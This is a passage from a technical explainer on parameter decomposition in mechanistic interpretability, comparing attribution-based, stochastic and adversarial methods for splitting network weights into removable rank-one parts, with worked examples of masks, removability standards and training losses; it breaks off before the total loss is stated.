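# Training with random masks so that parts of a neural network can be removed

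## What does it mean for a part of a neural network to be removable?

Parameter decomposition is a family of methods in mechanistic interpretability, the field that tries to reverse-engineer neural networks into steps a person can follow. A parameter decomposition splits a trained network's weights, the numbers that training adjusted, into many small parts and predicts which parts the network needs for each input. The other parts should be removable, meaning that taking them out should not change the output for that input.

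The main line of work consists of three methods. Attribution-based parameter decomposition (APD, January 2025) estimates how much each part affects the output and keeps only the k highest-scoring parts. Stochastic parameter decomposition (SPD, June 2025) removes parts at random, wholly or partly, throughout training, so that the parts it marks as unimportant have to be dispensable in practice. A network can pass these random removal tests and still rely on parts marked as unimportant, so adversarial parameter decomposition (VPD, April 2026) also trains against the most damaging removals it can find. How serious this weakness of SPD is depends on what "removable" means, and there are at least three reasonable definitions.

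### Weights, parts and masks

A layer of a neural network multiplies a vector of numbers, its activations, by a weight matrix, and usually passes the result through a simple nonlinear function. A common choice is ReLU, which turns negative numbers into zero and leaves the rest unchanged. The target model is the network that a researcher wants to take apart, and its weights stay frozen throughout.

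The obvious parts of such a network are its neurons, its layers and its attention heads (the units of a language model that move information between words). These often fail to line up with single computations, as Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues (2026), in *Interpreting Language Model Parameters*, the paper that introduced VPD, point out. SPD and VPD therefore build their parts from rank-one matrices. A rank-one matrix is the product of a column vector u and a row vector vᵀ. Applied to activations a, it gives u(v·a): it measures how far the activations point along v and outputs that amount of u. Each weight matrix W becomes a sum of such pieces, called subcomponents:

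W = u₁v₁ᵀ + u₂v₂ᵀ + u₃v₃ᵀ + …

A component is a vector in the space of all the network's weights. It is often a group of subcomponents that act together, possibly in different layers.

Ablating a part means multiplying it by a mask, m, which is 0 to remove the part or between 0 and 1 to weaken it. The mask can differ from one input to the next. The masked matrix is W′ = m₁u₁v₁ᵀ + m₂u₂v₂ᵀ + …, and setting every mask to 1 gives back the target model.

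*Stochastic Parameter Decomposition* (Bushnaq, Braun and Sharkey, 2025) gives every part a causal importance g between 0 and 1 on each input, defined by how far the part can shrink without changing the output. The permitted masks run from g to 1 and are given by m = g + (1 − g)r, where r is any number from 0 to 1. A part with g = 1 has to stay whole, and a part with g = 0.95 may shrink by up to five per cent. At g = 0 the part counts as unimportant and every mask is allowed, including a mask of 1, which leaves the part in. Most of the argument below depends on including that last case. Goodfire's *Paper Summary*, a lay account of VPD from the interpretability company behind much of the work, also includes it, saying that outside its own role, one should be able to take a good subcomponent out "(or not!)" without harm.

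A part can be idle on an input either because the activations are at right angles to v, so that v·a = 0 and the part outputs nothing, or because a later step discards what the part outputs. Both happen in a small network that *Interpretability in Parameter Space* (Braun, Bushnaq and colleagues, 2025) uses to test APD. The network compresses five input numbers into two and then expands them back to five, using the formula ReLU(WᵀWx + b). Its five features share two dimensions. This is an example of superposition, in which a network stores more features or circuits than it has dimensions or neurons, with small interference between them.

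Suppose the five columns of W are arrows of length 1 spread evenly round a circle, and only the first input is on, with value 1. Multiplying by W and then by Wᵀ gives 1 at the first output, about 0.31 at the two neighbouring outputs and about −0.81 at the two far ones. A bias b of −0.31 cancels the interference of 0.31 at the neighbours, and ReLU sets negative values to zero. Now suppose we mask the parts that belong to the other four features. In the first multiplication, these parts act on inputs of zero, so their masks make no difference. In the second, a mask m on a neighbour's part changes its value before ReLU to 0.31m − 0.31, which is zero or less for every m from 0 to 1, so ReLU still returns zero. Any combination of masks on the four inactive features therefore leaves the output unchanged. W has five natural parts even though its rank is two, which is why SPD and VPD allow more subcomponents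 than the rank of the matrix. Singular value decomposition, the standard way to split a matrix into rank-one pieces, would give at most two.

In other cases the output changes a little, and researchers need to measure how much. They can use squared error for outputs that are plain numbers. A language model outputs a probability for every possible next token (a word or a fragment of one), and the usual measure for these probabilities is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence. For target probabilities p and masked-model probabilities q, it is the sum over tokens of p log(p/q). It is zero when the two distributions are the same, and large when the masked model gives very low probability to a token that has high probability under the target model. If the target model gives two tokens 50% each and the masked model gives them 90% and 10%, the KL divergence is about 0.51 in natural logarithms. A reconstruction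 loss is a measure of this kind that training is designed to keep small.

### Why anyone wants removable parts

One reason to look for removable parts is to shorten the explanation of what a network does. Braun and colleagues start from the minimum description length principle, which holds that the shortest description of the data is the best. Their example is a network that stores the fact that the sky is blue in weights scattered over several layers. Those weights matter on inputs that require the fact. On all other inputs, one should be able to set them to zero, and an explanation of the network's behaviour there need not mention them. For a network with 10,000 parts, recording how strongly each one acts on an input takes 160,000 bits, at 16 bits per part. If only 200 parts act, recording their strengths and index numbers takes about 5,900 bits.

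Explanations of single inputs are of limited use unless they can be combined. A researcher who has explained how a model closes a bracket in one input, and then in another, would like to combine the two explanations into an account of how it closes brackets. This works only if the parts of the network listed for one input don't interfere with what the model does on the other.

Removability could also make it safer to edit a model. Bushnaq and colleagues imagine erasing a model's knowledge of biology by masking the parts that matter only in biology contexts. This would be safe for other subjects because those parts are removable there. In the edit they carried out, they instead rewrote the output of a subcomponent that responds to the eyes of emoticons such as ";)", so that the model completes emoticons with an "o", as shocked faces. The edit worked without training, but low-rank adapters,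 a form of fine-tuning that trains relatively few parameters, achieved the same change with fewer side effects when trained on 947 examples. With only ten examples, the adapters did better than the edit on the text around emoticons and worse on the rest of the data. The researchers also chose this task because the model seemed to have a few subcomponents devoted to it. Removability does not strictly justify this kind of edit, since it only concerns shrinking a part, not redirecting its output.

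*Weights Read and Write Features* (2026), which presents a different decomposition method, tests deletion directly. The test uses features found by a sparse autoencoder, a second network that re-expresses activations as a small number of active features. It deletes from the weights the parts with the largest estimated effect on a chosen feature, then runs the edited model on a million tokens. The score is the change in the chosen feature divided by the change in the others, and it is compared with the score for deleting an equal number of random parts. Beating random deletion is only weak evidence that someone could predict what an edit will do, but the ratio is a good measure because it accounts for how much else changes when a part is deleted.

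### Three standards

When a decomposition marks a set of parts as unimportant on some input, with g = 0 for each, this could mean three things. The weakest is that the output stays about the same when all of them are removed at once, which takes a single run of the network to check. A stronger reading is that the error is small on average when the parts are fully or partially removed at random, with each mask drawn uniformly between g and 1. The strongest is that the output stays about the same even under the permitted combination of masks that changes it most.

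Formally, all three methods adopt the strongest reading. Braun and colleagues already distinguished removing inactive components together from removing them "in any combination", including partially, and the SPD and VPD papers both define removability by a condition that must hold for every r. No one can test every combination, so APD relies on estimated effects, SPD on random samples, and VPD on both random samples and masks optimised to do damage.

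An example with two parts shows how the standards differ. On some input, one part contributes +1 to the output and the other contributes −1. They cancel, so the target model's output is the same as if neither existed. If a decomposition marks both as unimportant and multiplies them by masks m₁ and m₂, the pair contributes m₁ − m₂ instead of 0, and the squared error is (m₁ − m₂)².

| Standard | Masks | Squared error |
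|---|---|---|
| Remove all at once | m₁ = m₂ = 0 | 0 |
| Random mixtures | independent, uniform from 0 to 1 | 1/6 on average |
| Worst permitted mixture | one mask 0, the other 1 | 1 |

The 1/6 is the average square of the difference m₁ − m₂. Each uniform mask has variance 1/12, and the two masks are independent, so the variance of their difference is 1/12 + 1/12 = 1/6. The difference has mean zero, so its average square equals its variance.

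The two masks can be treated as coordinates in a square. The target model is at (1, 1) and complete removal is at (0, 0), with zero error at both. Weakening the two parts by the same factor moves along the diagonal between those corners, where the error is still zero. Errors occur off the diagonal and are largest at the other two corners. Random draws rarely land near those corners, so the squared error exceeds 0.81 in only one draw out of a hundred. Averaging the squared error over draws therefore detects the fault, but the average is only a sixth of the maximum.

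When two parts cancel each other on an input, Bushnaq and colleagues conclude that both are causally important on that input, because neither can be removed without the other. If the average error under random masks were exactly zero, the random and worst-case standards would be equivalent, since a continuous error that averages zero must be zero for every mask. But as the VPD paper notes, the loss practically never reaches zero, and then the average can greatly understate the worst case.

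Passing on average does not guarantee passing the first standard either. Suppose two parts are redundant, so that each alone would supply the needed output of 1, and the network caps their sum at 1. Removing both gives a squared error of 1, but uniform masks give an average of 1/12. It is sensible here to mark one part as needed and the other as removable. Redundancy also limits what any removal test can show about which parts the network uses. Bushnaq and colleagues acknowledge in the SPD paper that networks sometimes compensate for a missing part, so a network may use a part on an input even though the output does not depend on it.

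Some researchers would consider a cancelling pair unnecessary. In *Formal Mechanistic Interpretability*, Hadad, Katz and Bassan (2026) use verification software to prove that a circuit, a subset of the network that accounts for some behaviour, matches the full model over a range of conditions. One example has the same structure as the pair above. A Boolean network outputs the exclusive-or of several nodes. One node carries the input x₂, which is also the correct answer, and two others both carry x₁. In a circuit made of those three nodes, removing one copy of x₁ gives wrong answers, but removing both gives right ones. Hadad and colleagues conclude that the three-node circuit was larger than necessary.

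Their guarantee for removed parts also covers every permitted case, but here the cases are all the values that the removed nodes could jointly take on some allowed input. The output must stay within a tolerance for each of them. Two copies of x₁ agree on every input, so they would still cancel and the pair would pass. Masking the two parts separately breaks that agreement. Dropping the pair is reasonable for someone who wants the smallest circuit behind one behaviour, but it becomes a problem when parts have to mean the same thing across many inputs.

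### The lookup table

Bushnaq and colleagues show why with a deliberately useless decomposition. For every input x in the dataset, they invent a component θ_x whose weights reproduce the target model's output on x. This component has importance 1 on x and 0 on every other input. To make the components sum to the target model's weights θ, they add one last component equal to the difference and give it importance 0 everywhere. Each input then needs only one component, so the explanation is as short as possible. Removing all the unimportant components at once leaves θ_x alone, which gives the right output. The decomposition therefore passes the first standard on every input, even though it can be built without looking inside the network. It is only a lookup table for the dataset and tells us nothing about other inputs.

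Braun and colleagues described a similar case a year earlier, in which a set of expert networks, each competent at one task and unrelated to how the target model works, is combined with a remainder so that the parts add up to the target model.

A target model with one weight shows what goes wrong. Let the weight be 2, so that the output is 2x, and let the dataset have ten inputs. Each of the ten invented components must then equal 2, and the remainder is 2 − 20 = −18. On the input x = 1, one component is important and gives the correct output, 2. The other ten are unimportant: nine invented components that add up to 18, and the remainder, −18. These cancel, as in the cancelling pair, so removing all ten gives no error. But keeping the nine and removing only the remainder gives an output of 20, a squared error of 324. Uniform random masks give an average squared error of 30, so they are enough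 to expose the invented components in this example.

The same argument applies in general. If every combination of unimportant components has to be harmless on x, then θ_x must still give the right output on x when we add the component invented for another input x′, or any hundred such components. Inventing a separate component for each input doesn't guarantee this. With one weight there is no choice of component, but in a network with millions of weights, many weight vectors reproduce a given output, and adding a second arbitrary one to the first will generally spoil it. Only components that really do nothing on x can pass. A network that had memorised its dataset in separate, non-interfering pieces would also pass, and a table with one component per input would describe that network correctly.

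Keeping a remainder is not in itself a problem. VPD also keeps one, a matrix for whatever its subcomponents fail to capture, with importance fixed at 0. This matrix goes through the same random and worst-case masks as everything else, so the rest cannot depend on it unnoticed.

In the lookup table, the function that assigns importances has to recognise each input and switch on the matching entry, so that function does all the computation instead of the network's own weights. In the comments on *Attribution-based parameter decomposition*, the LessWrong post that announced APD, a reader worried that learned masks would find mechanisms the model does not have. One of APD's creators replied that the strict definition of inactivity rules this out. If the output must be the same along every path from "all components on" to "only the active ones on", the masks cannot perform any useful computation,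 however complex the function that picks them is.

### Merging explanations

The requirement that defeats the lookup table also makes explanations combine. Let S₁ be the set of parts that are important on input x₁, and S₂ the set for x₂. Keep every part that belongs to either set and remove the rest. From the standpoint of x₁, this keeps all the important parts whole, leaves in some unimportant ones (those only in S₂) and removes the others. That is a permitted combination of masks for x₁, so the output on x₁ survives. The same holds for x₂ with the roles exchanged. One reduced network now accounts for both inputs:

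f(x₁ | S₁ ∪ S₂) ≈ f(x₁ | S₁) and f(x₂ | S₁ ∪ S₂) ≈ f(x₂ | S₂),

where f(x | S) is the output on x when only the parts in S remain. With fractional importances, the larger of the two values serves as each part's mask, and it lies in the permitted range for both inputs.

The unions can keep growing, from a few prompts to all bracket closing and, in principle, to the whole model. Under the worst-case standard, the error does not build up as they grow. If no permitted mixture changes the output on x₁ by more than some amount, no union containing S₁ can either, because every such union is a permitted mixture for x₁. The weaker standards don't guarantee this. Removing everything else at once tests S₁ only by itself, not together with other parts. The average error over random masks may be small even when the error for one particular union is large.

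All of this assumes that a network's mechanisms combine by adding their weights. Braun and colleagues call this assumption parameter linearity and say that whether it holds for real networks is an empirical question. In the online discussion of *Stochastic Parameter Decomposition*, a sceptic objected that superposition means the same weights serve several computations, so the parts should add up to more than the network. A co-author replied that in the group's theoretical constructions, the weights of the separate circuits sum exactly to the network's weights. The circuits still interfere, because one circuit's weights respond slightly to another's activations.

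That interference makes the worst-case standard too strict if taken literally. Suppose 1,000 circuits in a network are idle on some input, and each adds a stray +0.01 or −0.01 to the output with equal probability. Together they typically shift the output by about 0.3. Removing only the 500 or so negative ones would change the output by about 5, although each circuit contributed almost nothing. Bushnaq and colleagues would like to count such circuits as unimportant, but say they have no fully satisfying account of how much robustness to demand. For now, they suggest considering which removals someone studying or editing the model would actually make, and on which inputs. A mask meant to remove knowledge of biology is very unlikely to match the stray noise on an unrelated sentence, and if it did, it would spoil the output on that sentence and little else. If a mask changes the output on many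 unrelated inputs, that is evidence of a systematic fault in the decomposition, and VPD's training is meant to look for such masks.

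## How does top-k attribution decide which parts to keep?

On each input, APD trains the highest-scoring components to reproduce the target model's output alone. The components start out random, and APD repeats the scoring and training for thousands of steps, so the scores help shape the components they rank.

### From weights to a sparse pass

Braun and colleagues write all the weights of the target model as one long vector θ* and create C random components of the same length, P₁ to P_C. A faithfulness loss trains them to add up to the target model's weights:

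L_faithfulness = Σᵢ (θ*ᵢ − Σ_c P_c,ᵢ)²

Here i runs over the individual weights. The biases stay outside the decomposition, as one extra component that is always on.

Each component is as long as the whole weight vector, so it can span several layers, and its matrices can have any rank. Lee Sharkey, a co-author of the APD paper, explained why in a podcast interview, *Lee Sharkey on Attribution-based Parameter Decomposition* (Filan, 2025). Some language models represent the days of the week as points on a circle. A mechanism that works on the circle is easier to describe as one two-dimensional object than as seven separate directions.

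Next, APD scores the components using gradients, which measure how fast an output changes when a weight changes slightly. Multiplying each gradient by the component's entry for that weight, and adding up the results, predicts the effect of removing the component, provided the gradients stay the same all the way down to zero. The attribution of component c on input x combines these predictions over all d outputs:

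A_c(x) = √[ (1/d) Σ_o ( Σᵢ ∂f_o(x)/∂θᵢ · P_c,ᵢ )² ]

When only the first feature is on, at value 1, the network that squeezes five features into two dimensions gives a first output of 1 − 0.31 = 0.69 and zero for the other four. The gradient estimate of how much the first feature's component affects the first output is 2, because the weights act twice, in W and in Wᵀ. Removing that component would lower the output by only 0.69. The other four components correctly score zero. APD uses only the order of the scores, so the overestimate doesn't affect which components it keeps here.

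APD pools the scores for a batch of B inputs and keeps the k × B highest, a procedure called batch top-k. This keeps an average of k components per input but allows more for inputs that need them. In one of the test models, each of 100 features is on with a probability of 1%. Inputs have one active feature on average, but only 37% have exactly one, while 37% have none and 26% have two or more. A drawback is that the components kept for an input depend partly on which other inputs are in its batch.

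The kept components add up to a new weight vector κ(x), and APD runs the network a second time with these weights. The paper calls this the sparse forward pass. The minimality loss compares its output with the target model's:

L_minimality = D( f(x | θ*), f(x | κ(x)) )

D is a measure such as squared error or KL divergence. For some models, Braun and colleagues also train the sparse pass to match hidden activations, because the components could otherwise produce the right output through a different computation. They have no principled rule for how closely the activations should match. A perfect match would be the wrong target, since theory predicts that idle components add a little noise to the hidden activations, which later nonlinearities filter out.

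### Why the components also have to be simple

A single component equal to the whole network would satisfy both of these losses with k = 1. APD therefore needs a reason to split the network up, which a simplicity loss provides. Ideally it would count the ranks of all the matrices in the kept components. Rank changes in jumps, so it has no useful gradient, and APD penalises the singular values instead. These are the sizes of the rank-one pieces that a singular value decomposition produces:

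L_simplicity = Σ_c s_c(x) Σₘ λ_c,ₘᵖ

Here s_c(x) is 1 for kept components and 0 for the rest, λ_c,ₘ are the singular values of all of component c's matrices, and p is at most 1 (the experiments used 0.9 or 1). The penalty favours low rank. With p = 0.9, a matrix with singular values 1 and 0 adds 1 to the penalty, while a matrix of the same overall size with singular values 0.71 and 0.71 adds about 1.46.

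The full loss is L_faithfulness + β L_minimality + α L_simplicity. The weight α controls how finely APD divides the network, and the idealised version of the loss, based on description length, shows why. Suppose that recording a rank-one piece's strength on an input takes α bits and that recording a component's index takes log₂C bits. Two pieces can be separate components or one merged component. Among the inputs that use at least one of them, let q be the fraction that use both. The average cost is (1 + q)(α + log₂C) bits if the pieces are separate and 2α + log₂C bits if they are merged, so merging is cheaper when

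q > α / (α + log₂C).

With 1,024 components and 16 bits per strength, two pieces should merge if they occur together on more than about 62% of those inputs. If α is zero, everything merges and the decomposition returns the target model.

Two mechanisms that always act together will therefore end up in one component, however different they seem. Filan gave the example of a car, whose steering wheel and speedometer are both active whenever it is moving. Sharkey agreed that APD can only separate such mechanisms if the data include cases where one is active without the other. He also accepted that APD would return the original network if that network used all its mechanisms on every input, as small networks trained on modular addition might.

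### What top-k selection gets right

The smaller network that APD reports for an input is the same one it trains to give the right output for that input. The researcher sets the average number of components per input, k, and can check directly how well the network works with that many. APD doesn't need a second network to learn which components matter, which avoids the risk of such a network making mistakes or taking over part of the computation. The components can have several dimensions and span several layers, so nobody has to group smaller pieces together afterwards.

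Scoring by gradient also rules out some decompositions that would pass a test of joint removal alone. One example is the earlier lookup table for a single weight of 2, which has ten invented components equal to 2 and a remainder of −18. On the input x = 1, each invented component has an attribution of 2 and the remainder has an attribution of 18. If APD keeps one component, it keeps the remainder, and the output is −18 instead of 2. The target model's gradients determine which component is kept, so APD can't choose the invented component that matches the input.

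Braun and colleagues tested APD on small networks whose mechanisms they believed they already knew. APD found a component for every feature in the superposition network with five features in two dimensions, and in a larger one with 40 features in ten dimensions. The cosine similarity between the components and the true weight columns averaged 0.998 for the small network and 0.996 for the large one, where 1 means that two vectors point the same way.

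A harder test used a network with 50 neurons that approximates 100 functions, one per input feature, each of the form x + ReLU(x). Most neurons contribute to several functions, so splitting the network into individual neurons would not separate the functions. APD started with 130 components and learned one for each of the 100 functions. Results were similar when the researchers divided the 50 neurons between two layers, although more components then covered two functions instead of one.

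### Choosing k

To get these results, the team needed a suitable k. Sharkey told Filan that they searched for values that produced the known mechanisms, which is impossible for a network whose mechanisms nobody knows. The obvious guess would be the average number of features active on an input. The settings in the APD paper suggest that this is only a rough guide:

| Target model | Average number of active features | k used |
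|---|---|---|
| 5 features in 2 dimensions | 0.25 | 0.211 |
| 40 features in 10 dimensions | 2 | 1 |
| 100 functions, 50 neurons | 1 | 1.28 |
| 4 hand-coded functions | 0.2 | 0.2217 |

For the network with 100 functions, Braun and colleagues compared k = 1.28 with k = 1. They chose the higher value so that a batch would almost never contain more active features than kept components. But most batches then had more kept components than active features, and APD used the extra ones by spreading some functions over several components. When the researchers allowed only one component per input, the error was large for a sizeable minority of the functions. With k = 1, fewer functions had this problem, but about half of all batches contained more active features than kept components, so APD put two complete functions into some components.

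Neither value gave a clean result. In the two-layer version of the network, limiting each component to rank one in each layer fixed most of the problem, because a rank-one matrix cannot represent two such functions.

A low k also disfavors any component that nearly every input needs, because that component takes up a place for nearly every input. Bushnaq and colleagues later concluded in the SPD paper that APD had wrongly split one matrix of this network into about 100 pieces instead of a single component, and they attributed this to a badly chosen k.

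The SPD and APD papers agree that APD needs extensive tuning, but they differ on how sensitive it is to k. The SPD paper calls k "hyper-sensitive", while the APD paper says the weights of the loss terms matter most, with k somewhat behind. Filan asked why the description-length principle could not choose k by itself. Sharkey answered that the principle gives a trade-off, not a single best value, because someone still has to decide how much error to tolerate and how simple the components should be.

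### Components that miss the cut

Each component is either kept or left out, so a component outside the top k plays no part in the sparse pass on that input and gets no gradient from the minimality or simplicity loss. Its only gradient comes from the faithfulness loss, and that gradient is the same vector for every component, −2(θ* − Σ_c P_c). The vector reflects the error in the components' sum but doesn't indicate which components should change.

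Suppose an input needs component A, but B scores slightly higher and k = 1. The sparse pass then trains B to perform A's function. This tends to raise B's score on similar inputs, so B is more likely to be selected again, and the sparse pass gives no signal that A was the better choice.

The same feedback can also help components specialise. Sharkey described to Filan how two random components may at first share a feature. One of them will have a slightly higher score, and training strengthens it until it handles the feature alone. Whether this produces a specialised component or locks in a mistake depends on which component leads early on. Some components never get the higher score and "die", meaning that no input in the training data activates them. Braun and colleagues allowed for this by starting with more components than they needed: 50 for 40 features, 130 for 100 functions, and 200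 for the two-layer network. Bushnaq and colleagues add that a small change in a score can swap one component for another, which tends to make training unstable.

### When gradients misjudge removal

Attributions are first-order estimates, which extend the slope at the current weights in a straight line down to zero. They can fail badly when a function is saturated, meaning its output has levelled off. Sharkey's example was attention in a language model, where a softmax function divides each head's attention among tokens in shares that add up to 1. With two tokens, the first token's share is 1/(1 + e⁻ᶻ), where z is the first token's score minus the second's.

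If component A supplies all of z, with z = 10, the share is 0.99995. The slope there is about 0.000045, and A's attribution is ten times that, or 0.00045. But removing A would lower the share to 0.5, a change about 1,100 times larger than its attribution. If a second component, B, adds 0.01 directly to the output, the total is about 1.01 and B's attribution is 0.01, which is 22 times A's. With k = 1, APD keeps B and drops A, so the output falls to 0.51, whereas keeping A would have left an error of only 0.01.

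ReLU can cause the same failure. If one component contributes −8 to a neuron and the others contribute +5, the neuron's output and gradient are both zero, so the −8 component scores zero even though removing it would raise the output to 5. Integrated gradients, which average the gradient along the path from full weight to zero, would get both examples right.

It is uncertain how much these errors harmed APD in practice. The most likely case of harm is a hand-built network that computes four wave-like functions, each with its own ten neurons and its own on-off switch. Small changes to the settings changed the result a lot, and even in the run shown in the paper, which the paper calls cherry-picked, some weights ended up in the wrong components. Sharkey blamed gradient attributions. But in the online discussion of the post by Apollo Research, where the team developed APD, a team member wrote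 that they had earlier tried scoring components by removing them one at a time, mostly on this network, and noticed little difference. Another participant reported that gradient scores are usually almost identical to scores from actual removal. Poor attributions are a risk in networks with attention, which APD's test models did not have, but they are probably not the main reason APD was hard to train on small networks.

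### Shrinkage and cost

The simplicity loss makes components smaller as well as simpler. Suppose the correct singular value for a kept component is 1, and training chooses the value λ that minimises (1 − λ)² + 0.2λ, where the first term is the squared reconstruction error and the second is the penalty with p = 1. The minimum is at λ = 0.9. Compared with λ = 1, this lowers the penalty by 0.02 and raises the error by only 0.01, so the component shrinks even if its direction is accurate.

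APD's components shrank in this way. In the two superposition networks, they averaged 89% and 94% of the length of the true weight columns. Braun and colleagues suspect the cause is a trade-off between the minimality and simplicity losses, which interference between features makes worse. In the network with 100 functions, they attribute much of the shrinkage to batch top-k, which spread functions over several components.

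Shrinkage also conflicts with the faithfulness loss. Bushnaq and colleagues point out that if the right component has only 90% of its proper weight, some other component has to supply the missing tenth for the components to sum to the target model's weights. The simplicity loss applies only to kept components, so it doesn't penalize weight in a component that isn't kept on that input. The target model uses that tenth of the weight on the input, but the components APD keeps don't include it.

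APD needs a lot of memory because every component takes as much as the target model. The language model that Bushnaq and colleagues decomposed in the VPD paper has 67 million parameters, so splitting it into 10,000 full-size components would mean storing 670 billion numbers. In the worst case, memory grows with the square of the model's size, because a larger network may also contain more mechanisms. Computing the attributions takes one backward pass for each output, and a language model has an output for every token in its vocabulary, often tens of thousands. Braun and colleagues expected that a randomised estimate could reduce this to one backward pass, and that low-rank components would save memory.

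### One removal per input

At each training step, the sparse pass tests one removal per input, taking out every component outside the top k at once. If there are 130 components and an input keeps one, each of the other 129 can be either kept or removed, which gives 2¹²⁹ combinations even without partial removals. APD's only guard against problems in the untested combinations is the attributions, which affect the ranking but are not part of the loss.

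Two components that cancel each other can therefore go unpenalized. Suppose a target weight of 3 consists of components with weights 3, 0.5 and −0.5. On the input x = 1, with k = 1, APD keeps the first, and the minimality and faithfulness losses are both zero. But removing only the −0.5 component changes the output from 3 to 3.5. The two dropped components each have an attribution of 0.5, which reflects their influence, but nothing in the loss lowers those scores.

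Filan asked Sharkey why APD did not also train the dropped components to matter less. Sharkey thought the idea could be useful but did not recall trying it. An earlier version of APD was the closest to this idea. It had no k and instead penalised every attribution, using the loss Σ_c |A_c(x)|ᵖ. Braun and colleagues report that it worked less well than top-k, but they did not know why and did not explore it thoroughly.

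They did test other removals after training. On the network with 100 functions, they removed random sets of 50 components but kept the ones responsible for the active features. In 10,000 such removals with a single feature active, the output changed only slightly. Across the training data, the error rose a little when they kept the responsible components and a lot when they did not. Most components had therefore specialised, although APD had never trained on these combinations. But the errors formed two clusters, because some components also carried part of a second function. Removing such a component increased the error whenever the second function's feature was active, even though that function was not supposed to need it.

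Apollo Research called the training process "painfully brittle" and planned to replace the attributions with masks trained along with the components. It also noted that limiting the rank of components made training more stable. SPD adopted both changes. Until then, the random removals had served only as a check on finished decompositions. Stefan Heimersheim, one of APD's creators, suggested using an early version of them as a training loss.

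## How does training with random masks work?

SPD makes random removals its main training signal. At every step it masks each part by a random amount within the part's permitted range, compares the masked model's output with the target model's, and adjusts the parts and their causal importances to reduce the difference. A small penalty pushes the importances down, so each one settles near the lowest value that keeps the output close to the target model's. Goodfire's *Towards Scalable Parameter Decomposition* compares the process to Jenga, in which players remove blocks from a tower while trying to keep it standing.

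### One training step

SPD gives each weight matrix a chosen number of subcomponents, C, and starts them at random values. In the Cognitive Revolution podcast episode *Untangling Neural Network Mechanisms*, the host asked Sharkey why the subcomponents don't start as weak copies of the trained matrix. Sharkey answered that this would conflict with making every subcomponent rank one.

The steps below use the earlier example of a target weight of 3 split into parts of 3, 0.5 and −0.5. APD could leave the two small parts in place because it removed both at once and they cancelled.

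1. The target model runs on a batch of inputs. SPD stores its outputs and the activations that enter each weight matrix. On the input x = 1, the output is 3.
2. A predictor assigns every part a causal importance g on every input. Suppose it gives the first part 1 and the other two 0.
3. SPD draws a random number r between 0 and 1 for every part and input. Suppose the draws are 0.6, 0.9 and 0.3.
4. Each mask is m = g + (1 − g)r. The first part's mask is 1 whatever its draw. The other two masks are 0.9 and 0.3.
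5. The masked parts add up to a new matrix, W′ = Σ_c m_c u_c v_cᵀ. Here that is 3 + 0.45 − 0.15 = 3.3.
6. The network runs again with the masked weights, and SPD compares the two outputs. The squared error is 0.3² = 0.09.
7. An optimiser changes the parts and the predictor slightly, in the direction that lowers this error and three other losses.

Every input in the batch has its own masks, so each input effectively runs through a different network. In a language model, the masks also differ from token to token.

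### The importance predictor

Measuring directly how far each subcomponent can shrink on each input would take far too many runs of the network, so SPD learns to predict it. In the version that Bushnaq and colleagues tested in the SPD paper, each subcomponent has its own very small neural network, whose only input is the subcomponent's inner activation, h = v·a. This small network has one hidden layer, with 16 neurons in most of the experiments, and outputs a single number, which a final function clips to the range from 0 to 1.

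A predictor with 16 hidden neurons has 49 adjustable numbers. A subcomponent of a matrix with 1,000 columns and 50 rows has 1,050, so the predictors add relatively few. Sharkey told The Cognitive Revolution that in practice the predictors learned "a slightly fancy threshold".

The activations in h come from the target model, not the masked one. SPD therefore computes all the importances before it masks anything, and masking an early layer cannot change the importances in a later one.

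A predictor that depends only on h will sometimes rate a part as important when it could be removed, because a later step may discard the part's output and h may not show that this will happen. Christensen and Smith (2025), in *Decomposition of Small Transformer Models*, give the example of a text that mentions a river bank and then a bank manager. If both occurrences of "bank" produce the same activations at some matrix, the predictor gives each part of that matrix the same importance on both, although the second is probably more relevant to predicting what follows "manager". Christensen and Smith therefore put a small attention layer before the predictors so that the predictors can use information from other tokens. VPD uses a single large transformer, the type of network behind most language models, which receives the activations from every decomposed matrix at once.

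Even a predictor this powerful can't do the network's computation for it, because the random draw limits its control over the parts. It can keep a part fully on by giving it an importance of 1, but it can't keep one off. After training, a researcher can also discard the predictor and add up the unmasked parts, which should give back the target model.

### The four losses

The first loss ties the parts to the target model's weights:

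L_faithfulness = (1/N) Σ_l Σ_i,j ( Wˡ_i,j − Σ_c uˡ_c,i vˡ_c,j )²

Here l runs over the L weight matrices, i and j over the rows and columns of each, c over its parts, and N is the total number of weights. This loss is APD's faithfulness loss, averaged over the weights. Without it, the parts would only have to give the right outputs on the training data. If some feature never appeared in the data, the weights that handle it could take any value, and comparing outputs would not reveal the error. Because the loss is an average, a single wrong weight counts for less in a large model. This is probably why Christensen and Smith multiplied the loss by 1,000 for a very small transformer and by 1,000,000 for GPT-2-small, a language model that OpenAI released in 2019.

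The second loss is the comparison of outputs in the training step, with all the matrices masked at once:

L_stochastic = (1/S) Σ_s D( f(x | W′(r⁽ˢ⁾)), f(x | W) )

S is the number of random draws per input, W′(r⁽ˢ⁾) is the set of masked matrices for draw s, and D is squared error or KL divergence. The third loss masks one matrix at a time and leaves the others as they are in the target model:

L_layerwise = (1/LS) Σ_l Σ_s D( f(x | W¹, …, W′ˡ(r⁽ˢ⁾), …, Wᴸ), f(x | W) )

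Both losses compare final outputs, even when only an early matrix is masked. SPD needs the second loss because masking one matrix at a time can miss parts that can substitute for each other. Suppose the two redundant parts from the earlier example are in different layers. If only one layer is masked at a time, the other part is always intact and the error is always zero. Training would then mark both parts as unimportant, although removing both would destroy the output. When SPD masks both layers together, the average error is large enough to make one of them worth keeping.

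A run in which every part has a random mask gives a noisy signal. The layerwise loss masks one matrix at a time, which makes it easier to tell which parts caused an error. In principle, this extra loss should barely change the best solution, because if the parts add up to the target's weights, masking one matrix is a special case of masking all of them, with r = 1 everywhere else.

Christensen and Smith add that the layerwise loss makes it harder for the parts to form a different network with the same behaviour. For example, doubling all the weights before a ReLU and halving all those after it leaves the output unchanged, but making only the first change doubles the output. The faithfulness loss also rules this out.

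Bushnaq and colleagues report in the VPD paper that training with both reconstruction losses worked better than training with either alone, because together they cover a wider variety of removals. But the layerwise loss needs one run of the network per matrix. The language model in that paper has 24 decomposed matrices, so a step with one draw would take 26 runs: one of the target model, one with everything masked, and 24 with a single matrix masked. VPD replaces the two losses with one that masks a random selection of matrices, from a single matrix up to all of them, in one run. Christensen and Smith had already used a similar loss on random subsets of layers.

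The last loss is the importance penalty:

L_importance = Σ_l Σ_c |gˡ_c(x)|ᵖ

The exponent p is a positive number that the researcher chooses. Without this penalty, the predictor could give every part an importance of 1 on every input. All the masks would then be 1, so the masked model would be the same as the sum of the parts, and any random split of the weights would give a perfect score.

The total loss is a weighted sum, averaged over the inputs in the batch:

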